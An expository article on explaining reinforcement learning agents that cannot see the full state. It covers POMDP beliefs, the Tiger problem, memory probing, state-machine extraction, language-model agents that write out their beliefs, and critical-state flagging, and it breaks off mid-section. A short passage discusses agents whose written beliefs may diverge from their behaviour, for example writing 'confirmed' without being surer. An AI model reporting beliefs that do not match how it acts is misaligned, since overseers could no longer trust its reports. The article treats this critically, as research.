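# Explaining reinforcement learning agents that cannot see the full state of their environment

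## What hidden state does to an agent, and why people must be told and asked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a warehouse or a road junction, and after each action it receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the immediate result. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and when a neural network produces it, it is hard to work out by inspecting the network. Explainable reinforcement learning is a research area that aims to make such behaviour understandable to people.

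Explaining an agent gets harder when it cannot see all the relevant facts. A search drone does not know where the missing person is. A self-driving car needs a few moments to detect whether a side road is clear. Such agents act on a guess about what they cannot see, so sensible behaviour can look wrong to someone who knows the facts. People therefore need to be told what the agent's guess is, and the agent sometimes needs to ask them for the facts it lacks, and both tasks start from the same mathematics.

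### From visible states to beliefs

When the agent can see the full state, the usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four parts: a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which in an MDP maps states to actions. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the run ends after every step.

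The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward expected from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from the next state. If an agent has accurate Q-values for the best policy, it can act well just by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows the present state, though it may be very unsure what an action will do. Many real settings break that assumption, and the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops it. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, operations researchers developed it, and AI researchers later took it up for planning. A POMDP keeps the four parts of an MDP and adds a set $\Omega$ of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing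 $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The full tuple is $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$, and many authors list $\gamma$ as a seventh item. The goal is still to collect as much reward as possible, but the agent now receives only $o$, a hint about the true state.

An agent that cannot see the full state needs to remember more than its latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Adding some randomness to its choices helps it escape loops, but only a little. In an earlier paper, *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman warn that even the best policy that treats observations as states can perform arbitrarily badly.

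The POMDP answer is to remember a *belief* $b$, the probability of each possible hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state $s'$. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so they add up to 1.

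A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the rule. Four cells stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the agent can tell only whether it is at the goal. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief in cells one, two and four becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief shifts to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the last cell, although its only observations are two failures to see the goal.

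### Why the belief is enough

A belief stays the same size while the history of observations and actions grows, but it keeps everything the agent needs from that history to choose its actions. The expected reward of an action is an average over states, weighted by the belief, $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The belief and the action also determine the chances of the possible next observations, and the update rule computes the next belief from the current belief, the action and the new observation. If two histories end in the same belief, the same future actions therefore lead to the same expected rewards and chances of future observations, so no policy can gain by treating the histories differently. Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, splits this result into two theorems. The first shows that the belief can be updated without the earlier history, and the second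 shows that the action value of a history equals the action value of its belief.

The most likely state cannot replace the full belief, because an agent would then act the same whether it was 51% or 99% sure, although at 51% it probably ought to gather more information. Cassandra and colleagues describe a subtler shortcut, which averages the Q-values of the fully visible problem, weighted by the belief. This amounts to assuming that the agent will know the state for certain after the next step. An agent that plans this way ignores the value of the information an action brings, so it has no reason to go out of its way to read a sign.

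### Tiger

The standard toy problem in this field is Tiger, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to show what optimal behaviour looks like. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

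The hidden state is the tiger's position, and before any listening the belief is 0.5 for each side. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the updated belief that it is on the left is $0.85 \times 0.5$ divided by $0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5$, which is 0.85. A second sound from the left raises this belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2) = 0.970$, and a third raises it to 0.995. A sound from the right cancels one from the left, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other.

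If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$.

| Lead of one side, in sounds | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

When the agent has a single decision left in Tiger, opening has a higher expected reward than listening only if $p$ is above 0.90, because listening gives a reward of $-1$. The threshold would be $100/110$, or about 0.909, if the agent could instead do nothing for a reward of 0, but Tiger has no such action.

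Under the policy that Kaelbling and colleagues compute, an agent with two decisions left always listens first, even when it is nearly certain where the tiger is. Opening a door randomly repositions the tiger, so an agent that opened first would return to a belief of 0.5, and its best last action would be to listen. For an agent with a belief of 0.970, opening now and listening afterwards gives an expected total reward of 5.7, compared with 6.6 for listening now and then opening unless the new sound contradicts the earlier ones.

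In the endless game with discounting, the optimal rule is to keep listening until one side leads by two sounds. The lead required depends on how much time the agent has and how accurate its hearing is. If the game ended after one door, with no discounting, it would be better to wait for a lead of three (an expected total of 5.2, against 4.0 for a lead of two). Kaelbling and colleagues find that if listening were right only 65% of the time, the agent in the endless game would need a lead of five.

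### Memory in place of a computed belief

The best Tiger agent doesn't need to compute a probability. Its policy can be written as a graph of five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. Each sound moves the agent from one node to another, so in effect it keeps a running count. Someone who knows the rules of Tiger can work out that a particular node corresponds to a belief of 0.85, but the agent doesn't store that number. Such graphs, called finite-state controllers, make POMDP policies practical to run but not easy to follow. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) is motivated by the difficulty of validating or trusting black-box policies, especially under uncertainty.

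Most trained agents are in a similar position, for two reasons. The first is the amount of computation required. Even over a finite number of steps, finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete, and the exact methods that Cassandra and colleagues review can take time exponential in the size of the problem. The largest problem they examined had 23 states. POMDP models now reach millions of states, but tracking a belief is still demanding for a robot's onboard hardware. The second and more fundamental reason is that the update rule needs $T$ and $O$, which an agent that learns from experience does not have.

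Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe in general terms what such agents do instead. The agent keeps an *agent state* $z$, updates it with a fixed or learned function, $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)$, and uses it to choose an action. The simplest agent state is a window of the last few observations. Another common choice is a recurrent neural network, which passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next (*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A belief is also an agent state, and it has a clear meaning.

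Sinha and Mahajan show that an agent state loses nothing if it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. Beliefs meet both conditions, but windows often fail. In Tiger, for example, an agent that remembers only the last two sounds cannot tell right-right from left-right-right. The belief that the tiger is behind the right door is 0.970 after right-right, but only 0.85 after left-right-right, where right leads by one sound. Opening the left door is therefore worth +6.7 in the first case and −6.5 in the second.

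A learned vector may do better than a window, but its numbers are unlabeled, and only experiments can show whether anyone can read a belief out of it. Such experiments are possible at least for the many agents that train in simulators, where a researcher can compare the agent's memory with the true hidden state. Lambrechts describes methods that use the hidden state during training but withhold it from the finished agent. Agents trained partly in this way have controlled plasma in a fusion reactor and raced drones at champion level.

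### Three things "unsure" can mean

The belief measures the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state, which is already settled. The tiger is behind one of the doors, but the agent does not know which. Listening reduces this uncertainty, as would being told by someone who can see behind the doors.

Asking a person or looking harder can reduce an agent's uncertainty about hidden state, but not about chance outcomes, because these have not happened yet. For example, nobody can tell the agent where the tiger will be after the next reset or whether the next sound will mislead. An MDP agent, which always knows its state, also faces this uncertainty about outcomes.

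Too little training can also leave an agent uncertain about the rules of the environment. Suppose the agent's hearing is right only 65% of the time, but after little practice the agent assumes 85%. After two sounds from the left, its computed belief is 0.970, while the correct figure is 0.775. At the correct probability, opening the right door is worth −14.7, but the agent expects +6.7. The agent cannot detect the error from its belief, and further sounds from the left would only make it more confident. Kaelbling and colleagues state explicitly that the belief gives the true probabilities because the update uses a correct model, so there is no such guarantee when the model is wrong. The natural remedy is more experience, or advice from someone who knows that the hearing is poor.

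Sinha and Mahajan mention earlier work that divides an agent's memory in a matching way, into a situational state that summarises the agent's current circumstances and an epistemic state that summarises what it knows about the environment. A warning that reads only "the agent is unsure" does not distinguish the two, so the person who receives it cannot tell whether to supply a fact, order more training or accept the risk.

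### Why people need an explanation

Information-gathering is easily mistaken for indecision. POMDPs do not formally separate actions that change the world from actions that inform the agent, and most actions do some of both. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection with two possible routes. Its estimates of oncoming traffic improve while it waits and get worse when it moves. The car waits longer than a fully informed driver would, then takes the less efficient route, because the better one would mean entering the junction and becoming less sure about the traffic while there. A passenger who can see that the road is clear sees the car hesitate and then choose the worse route. The Tiger agent that listens once more at a belief of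 0.970 would look just as foolish to someone who could see behind the doors.

Good decisions can also end badly. A Tiger agent that follows the optimal rule opens a door when its belief that the door is safe is 0.970, so about 3 openings in 100 meet the tiger. The agent made no mistake in those cases, and an engineer who changed the policy because of one would make it worse. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, show the effect in a simulated search and rescue task. A robot looks for a target whose location it does not know, and the optimal policy finds it, earning a discounted reward of 270. A user who now knows where the target was can draw a path that would have earned 334. But averaged over all the places where the target might have been, the user's path does worse because it is less than half as good at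 finding the target. The comparison looks fair until somebody points out that the user knows the target's location and the robot did not.

Both problems arise because observers cannot see the agent's belief, only its actions and the part of the world in front of them. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) uses separate belief states for an all-seeing oracle, the robot and the human user, and the robot predicts the user's belief from the region the user can observe. The robot and the user can each be right about what they have seen and still expect different things. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, add that people readily treat systems that act over time as having minds, so explanations may have to be in terms of intent, beliefs and capabilities. Such explanations are fairly natural for a planner that computes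 a belief, but describing what a network "believes" requires evidence first if its memory is an unlabelled vector.

An agent can also close the gap through its behaviour. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which the agent chooses its behaviour partly for what an onlooker will infer from it. In that set-up, however, the observer has the limited view, and the agent has access to all the information, including what the observer sees. A Tiger agent lacks that access, and it is hard to see how its behaviour alone could explain its listening to someone who already knows where the tiger is.

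### Why agents need to ask

The person watching may know the hidden fact, and a POMDP can treat asking them as one more action that brings an observation. Kaelbling and colleagues list asking for directions alongside reading a map, and note that stopping to ask may delay the robot or use up energy. In Tiger, reaching a lead of two takes about 2.7 listens on average and still leaves a 3% risk of choosing the wrong door. A person who can see behind the doors could give the answer in one word. Whether the question is worth the delay or energy depends on the value of information, which is the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. The person may also be wrong or see only part of the scene, and a careful designer would include that in the observation function, as with any other unreliable sensor.

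People also know what they want, which sensors aimed at the environment cannot detect. Someone chose the figures +10 and −100 to reflect how bad the tiger is. If the penalty were 20, opening a door would have a positive expected reward once the probability that it was safe exceeded 0.667, and after a single sound the expected reward would already be +5.5. The search and rescue scenario of Kraske and colleagues relies on this kind of input. The human rescuer names regions of interest, the drone plans around them as well as around the missing person, and the user can then change the weight of each objective. A disagreement about the drone's route may come from different information about where the person is or from different views about which regions matter. These call for different remedies, and asking is often the quickest way to find out the cause.

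### Partial observability in the surveys

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning cover hidden state only briefly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. Its background section introduces POMDPs as one extension of the MDP, alongside multi-agent learning. It also describes a 2016 method by N. Wang and colleagues that fills sentence templates with parts of a POMDP, such as the probabilities of different outcomes. Its list of the field's needs includes comparisons between methods, better metrics, user studies and user interfaces, but does not mention agents that lack information.

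Baier and colleagues name partial observability among the things that make a policy harder to communicate, together with multiple objectives, constraints and model uncertainty. They ask when an agent should explain itself as well as how, but their short overview goes no further. Mahmud and colleagues, who work on the problem directly, saw a "significant gap" in the literature on explaining POMDP agents in 2024 and could point to only a handful of earlier attempts.

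## Finding out what a trained agent believes about what it cannot see

A planner that computes a belief can print it, but a trained network has only its memory, a vector of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to work out what those numbers encode about the hidden state. The methods below are ordered from those that leave a trained agent unchanged to those that build a readable belief into the agent.

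### Probing the memory

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some fact from the internal numbers of a larger one. To probe a Tiger agent, a researcher lets the trained agent play a few thousand games and saves its memory vector after every sound, along with the correct belief, which can be computed from a count of the sounds. The researcher then trains the probe to predict beliefs from vectors on some of the games and tests it on the rest. Probing does not change the agent, but it requires access to the network's internals and a model of the environment to compute the beliefs. A simulator that reveals the tiger's true position can replace that model, since a probe fitted to true positions can learn to output probabilities. After a single sound, however, even a perfect probe can name the tiger's side correctly no more than 85% of the time.

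Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much information about the belief the memory holds, in whatever form. They used *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate Q-values and repeated the measurement throughout training. In their main test, T-Maze, a sign at the start shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent must remember the sign until it reaches the junction.

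In a maze with a corridor of length 50, networks whose memory held more information about the belief collected more reward, with a correlation of 0.82. The best networks held about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, in a longer maze, a maze with random movements and two versions of a mountain walk. In the mountain walk, the agent senses only its altitude, with noise. The exact belief is too hard to compute there, so Lambrechts and colleagues approximated it with a set of sampled states.

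A researcher cannot tell from the total number of bits which hidden fact the memory holds. The T-Maze has 102 states, one for each combination of 51 positions and two possible treasure locations. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, and the treasure's location for just one. A network could therefore score 5.67 bits even if its memory no longer held the treasure's location, the only fact that matters at the junction. To explain what the agent remembers about the treasure, a researcher needs a separate probe for its location.

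Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also appear to store beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes transformers trained to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a process with hidden states. In the main example the process has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can actually occur form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's internal activations closely reproduced this fractal. The match is unlikely to be chance, and a linear projection is too simple to have computed much of the pattern itself. But these transformers only predicted symbols, without taking actions or earning reward, so the result does not show that an agent would use such a belief to make decisions.

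### Decodable information the agent may not use

Lambrechts and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a successful probe is not enough to establish that an agent uses the information in its memory. They added randomly drifting variables to the T-Maze that were unrelated to the treasure, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the memory lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones. With four irrelevant variables, however, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant part of the state, because there was much more to know about them. Probing this network could therefore reveal many "beliefs" that an optimal agent has no reason to use.

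A direct way to test whether an agent uses the belief that a probe reads from its memory is to edit the memory and watch the behaviour. For example, one could change the memory vector of a Tiger agent that has heard nothing so that the probe reads 0.970 for the left, then see whether the agent opens the right door. If it keeps listening, its policy probably relies on something other than what the probe reads. The edit must be plausible, because an agent may react strangely to a memory that never arises in play. Lambrechts and colleagues measured correlations and did not edit memories, but they did test agents that acted partly or wholly at random. Mutual information still rose during training, though it was lower the more random the behaviour was. This matters because people are most likely to want an explanation when the agent has ended up in an unusual situation.

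A probe can also hide an agent's mistakes. One Tiger agent assumes its hearing is right 85% of the time, when the true figure is 65%. After two sounds from the left, a well-fitted probe outputs the correct probability that the tiger is on the left, 0.775, but the agent opens the right door as if that probability were 0.970. The probe misses this error because the researcher fitted it to the truth about the tiger rather than to the agent's behavior.

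### Turning the memory into a small state machine

The best policy for Tiger fits into a graph of five nodes, and some researchers try to recover such a graph from a trained network. The method in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) takes a trained recurrent policy and inserts components that round its memory and observations to a limited set of codes. A researcher then runs the modified agent and builds a finite-state machine by recording which code follows which. This interferes with the agent more than probing does, but it ensures that the codes contain everything the modified policy remembers.

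Raw machines can be large, so the usual next step is to minimise them by merging states that lead to the same behaviour. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, object that this can merge states with different meanings. Suppose Tiger had a second, clearer kind of sound that took the belief from 0.5 to 0.995 at once. The agent would open the same door after one clear sound as after two ordinary ones, and the game would then restart, so minimisation would merge the two situations. Yet the risk of meeting the tiger is 3% after the two ordinary sounds and about 0.5% after the clear one. The merged machine still predicts every action, but it no longer shows how sure the agent had reason to be. Danesh and colleagues instead start from the unminimised machine and apply gentler reductions that keep the policy's main decision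 points. They also add a tool that shows which parts of an observation affected a decision, and report case studies on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

A planner's explicit policy can be converted into a small machine without a neural network. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting L*, a standard algorithm that learns a machine by querying a system about its responses. The resulting machine is far smaller than a table of the policy and sometimes performs better than the original. The improvement is useful if the machine replaces the original policy, but if the original stays in use, a machine that performs better describes a slightly different agent.

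*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* splits a policy into decision trees and a state machine while keeping its performance intact. Each tree describes simple behaviour that depends only on the current observation, and the state machine describes when to switch trees. In T-Maze, for example, one tree could be "go right, then up at the junction" and the other "go right, then down at the junction". The machine would pick a tree when the agent reads the sign. A person can follow this easily, and the choice of tree shows exactly what the agent remembers. Representations of this kind don't label their states, though, so someone still has to look at the histories that lead to a state to work out what belief it stands for.

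### Training the agent to produce an estimate

A developer who can retrain the agent can make its memory readable from the start. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, gave an agent a memory with only a few possible values. At each step, one part of the network picks the new memory value from the previous value and observation, and another part picks an action from the memory and the current observation. Both parts learn together from reward. To explain the trained agent, Nishimori and colleagues ran it 10,000 times and drew a graph of how it moved between pairs of observation and memory value.

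Nishimori and colleagues tried this on Tiger, with ten memory values and every reward divided by 100. The new agent did much better than an ordinary learner without memory, which did no better than chance. They say the graph shows that the agent opens a door after hearing the tiger on the other side two or more times in a row. The optimal rule is slightly different: open a door once one side leads by two sounds. For example, left-right-right ends with two in a row but a lead of only one. If the agent opens a door after any two matching sounds in a row, it picks the wrong door 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% under the optimal rule. Its expected total reward for a single door, in Tiger's usual units, is 2.3 instead of 4.0. A reader can therefore use the graph to find a flaw in the policy, although the paper does not mention this one.

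It does point out a flaw in the agent's behavior in the other test, where a map at the starting point shows the agent which of two ends is "heaven" and which is "hell". The agent wasted a move at the start when heaven was on the right. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits relatively simple tasks. With many memory values, or a hidden state made of continuous quantities, the graph would become too big to read.

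A second approach does not limit the memory's complexity and trains an extra output to describe the situation. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) call their version STRAT. At every step the agent predicts five short lines of text giving its position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The simulator supplies the correct text during training, so nobody has to label anything. The agent never receives that text as input.

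The test used 60 tasks in a small grid world where the agent sees a five-by-five window and must discover both the goal and the rules. The extra output helped the agent learn. It beat an otherwise identical agent without that output on all the medium-difficulty tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but neither solved the hardest. Probes could also more easily decode from STRAT's memory whether the target was in view, although the five lines do not include that fact. Training an agent to describe some hidden facts therefore seems to make others easier to decode.

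Nasir and colleagues present the text as a readable account of what the agent believes, but they report no accuracy for it. A simple accuracy score could mislead, because 66 of the 90 words and symbols never change, and an output that had learned only the template would get 73% of them right. A more serious problem is that the policy never reads the text, although both draw on the same memory. As with a probe, the text could be right about the agent's position while the policy ignored position altogether. The line about progress is a partial exception, because its training labels come from the agent's own estimate of future reward and not from the distance to the goal. It describes something the agent computes, but "closer" in that line means "more promising", which a reader might not expect.

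*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) uses RWKV, a family of recurrent networks that can train about as efficiently as transformers. The memory produces an estimate and a measure of uncertainty, and the policy receives only those two quantities. A person who reads them therefore sees the same numbers that determine the action.

The trial task resembles Tiger. The agent receives noisy hints about a hidden label, loses 0.05 each time it waits for another hint, and gains 1 for a correct guess or loses 1 for a wrong one. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies from game to game. Splitting the memory made almost no difference to the average reward, which was 0.919 with the split memory and 0.924 with an ordinary recurrent memory. When the noise was heavier than anything in training, the split memory scored 0.650 and the ordinary one 0.643,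 a gap smaller than the variation between the three training runs. The results on confidence are more useful for explanation, because an explicit estimate of uncertainty doesn't help a person much if it becomes inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions. The agent's implied probability of being right was off by about 2.5 percentage points on average within the training range, but by 16 under the heavier noise.

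Xiao also tried training the two quantities to match the correct belief. Under the heavier noise, this lowered the reward to 0.634 and made the confidence slightly worse. This evidence comes from only three runs on one toy task, but it suggests that matching the correct belief in training does not guarantee a correct belief elsewhere.

### What a written summary leaves out

Agents built on large language models can state their beliefs in ordinary words. Many already keep a written summary of their history, which they rewrite every few steps, because a long task produces more history than the model can usefully read. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat this summary as a replacement for the belief. The agent writes it from the history alone, so it cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the history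 does, and it usually contains less. Each summary also builds on the previous one, so the agent can recover a lost detail only by coming across it again.

In the Tiger problem, "the tiger is probably on the left" is a fair summary after either one or two sounds from the left. The best policy is to listen again after one sound and open a door after two, so an agent that has only the summary cannot tell which to do.

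Liu and colleagues look for such losses by asking the model, at each step, what progress its current memory shows and what information it still needs. They then measure how uncertain the model is about each word of its answer, and call the average *belief entropy*. In successful runs it tended to fall as evidence came in, while in failed runs it generally stagnated or rose. When they rewarded a model for summaries with low belief entropy, its accuracy on questions about a 3.5-million-token text rose from 71.9% to 75.2%. However, a summary that flatly states something false also gets a good score, because it leaves little uncertainty in the model's answer. "The tiger is on the left" would score better than "probably on the left", even if the agent had heard only one sound.

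### Claims with certainty words

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to make an agent record what it believes and how certain it is. The first model keeps a list of short claims about the environment, such as where an exit leads or what the agent is carrying, and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model chooses the action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation, but does not see the history. The two models train together. The second earns a reward for finishing the task, and the first earns rewards for claims that are true, up to date and properly formatted, for using a variety of labels, and for the agent's eventual success.

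On three kinds of text game, the version built on a four-billion-parameter model succeeded 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best trained alternative, which read the whole history. The alternative did better on the cooking games, by 75.5% to 69.0%. When a plain summariser replaced the first model, average success fell to 45.3%. The missing certainty words can't be blamed for the whole drop, because the summariser was also left out of the joint training. A first model that kept its labels but stayed fixed during the joint training reached 56.7%. The effect of the labels is clearer when the training is kept and the seven labels are cut to two, "confirmed" and "unknown". Success then fell from 79.3% to 65.3%, and for a smaller model from 72.8% to 68.3%. Finer degrees of certainty therefore seem to help the agent act, by an amount that depends on the model.

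A person can take some labels at face value but not others. Claims marked "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time and those marked "almost certain" at least 91%, as judged by another language model. Claims marked "unknown" were true 68% of the time early in a game and 54% later on. Singh and colleagues also scored all the labels together with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, on which lower is better. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so even 0.28 is worse than chance, although they describe it as well below the level of chance. Part of the poor score comes from counting "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although their instructions to the model define it as having no evidence, which is closer to "could be either".

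Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, tackle a related problem in agents that store conclusions for use in later sessions. For example, an agent might record that an online service has failed after it times out several times. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the record. Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, such as "failed" and "temporarily overloaded", each with a number between 0 and 1, and shows the agent all of them.

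The update rule is simple. If a new observation supports a conclusion with strength $\Delta$, the stored number $p$ becomes

$$p' = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

If the observation supports a competing conclusion instead, the number drops to 0.25. New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. Applying this to Tiger shows how far the numbers can be from a true belief, assuming the language model gives each sound a strength of 0.85.

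| Sounds so far | Correct belief in left | Stored number for left | Stored number for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 0.978 | none |
| Left, left, right | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Left, left, right, left | 0.970 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

As long as the evidence agrees, the rule stays close to Bayes' rule. But one contrary sound makes it rank the wrong side higher, because the drop to 0.25 is the same however much evidence came before. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored values are confidence scores for ranking, not calibrated probabilities, so displaying 0.85 as "85% likely" would mislead people.

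The scores are still useful. In simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 59.9% of the time with BeliefMem and 28.7% when it stored single conclusions. In a separate test on long conversations, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score in 87.7% of cases. When the researchers planted false conclusions in memory, the agent with BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as an agent with ordinary memory. Keeping the alternatives seems to matter more here than scoring them accurately.

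### Whether written beliefs match behaviour

Written beliefs are the easiest to read, but a model can produce sensible text that has little to do with how it acts. Training directly on the text could make the text an even less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour. If a developer penalised an agent for expressing doubt, perhaps because users found it annoying, the agent might learn to write "confirmed" more often without being any surer.

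Singh and colleagues reward the text directly, mostly for being true. However, one of their rewards is higher when the model spreads its claims evenly over the seven labels, whether or not its evidence is that varied.

Agent-BRACE has a structural safeguard that ordinary written reasoning lacks. The model that acts never sees the history, so anything it knows about earlier steps has to come from the list of claims or the latest observation. But the two models train together, so they may come to use words in a way that outsiders would misread. Success at the task doesn't rule this out, because an agent can evidently do well without anyone checking that its written beliefs are true. When Singh and colleagues removed the rewards for true and up-to-date claims, average success fell only from 79.3% to 75.3%, and on the cooking games it rose from 69.0% to 82.0%.

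Editing the text is a more direct test, and far easier than editing a memory vector. A researcher can change the claim that the key is in the kitchen to one that it is in the bedroom, leave everything else alone, and see which room the agent goes to. The researcher can then change only the label, from "confirmed" to "possible", and see whether the agent looks around before committing to a room.

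## Choosing which situations to flag

An agent may make thousands of decisions in an hour, too many for anyone to check the belief behind each one. Flagging therefore needs a score to rank situations and a threshold above which a person sees them. Most existing scores come from work on agents that see the full state, and they measure how much the choice of action matters. When part of the state is hidden, a person may also want to know how unsure the agent is, or whether an extra fact would help it. Scores based on these three criteria can flag different situations.

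### Critical states

On an empty highway it makes no difference whether a self-driving car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left. If the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call the braking case a critical state and give two formulas for finding such states. One uses the policy $\pi$:

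$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \{\, s : \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The designer chooses the threshold $t$. The other formula uses action values:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \Big\{\, s : \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t \,\Big\}$$

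The left-hand side, the *action-value gap*, is the reward that the agent would expect to lose by picking one action at random.

The entropy formula works only if the agent has some reason to act randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter. Many trained policies are nearly deterministic, so the formula would mark every state as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training with an algorithm that rewards randomness. They still found the action-value formula more reliable, because a policy could get this reward by exploiting quirks of the environment.

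The first of two user studies used the video game Pong, with 72 online participants and sets of critical states that the researchers had built by hand. One set was correct, and the other four each contained one error. One omitted a critical state, two labeled a harmless state as critical (one a mild error, the other an obvious one), and one showed the agent taking the wrong action. A sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust in the policy and their willingness to deploy it. Omitting a critical state or including a harmless one had no significant effect on the ratings. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set chose to take control in a critical position, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones correctly.

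The second study had 60 participants and two neural-network policies for highway driving, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. For each policy, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 time steps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters of similar states, and showed participants the most critical state from each cluster. Other participants saw a one-minute drive or randomly chosen states. Only participants who saw critical states took control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but this difference was not significant.

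Critical states therefore seem to help people tell a better policy from a worse one. However, participants in the Pong study reacted only weakly to missing states. This is more worrying for agents that cannot see the full state, because they can be expected to omit critical states routinely. If a car does not account for a possible pedestrian behind a parked van, it is unlikely to rate the situation as critical, and a person who reviews its list of critical states has to notice that this situation is missing.

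### Summaries of an agent's behaviour

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use a similar score to make short video summaries, much like a highlights reel of an athlete. Their importance score is the difference between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

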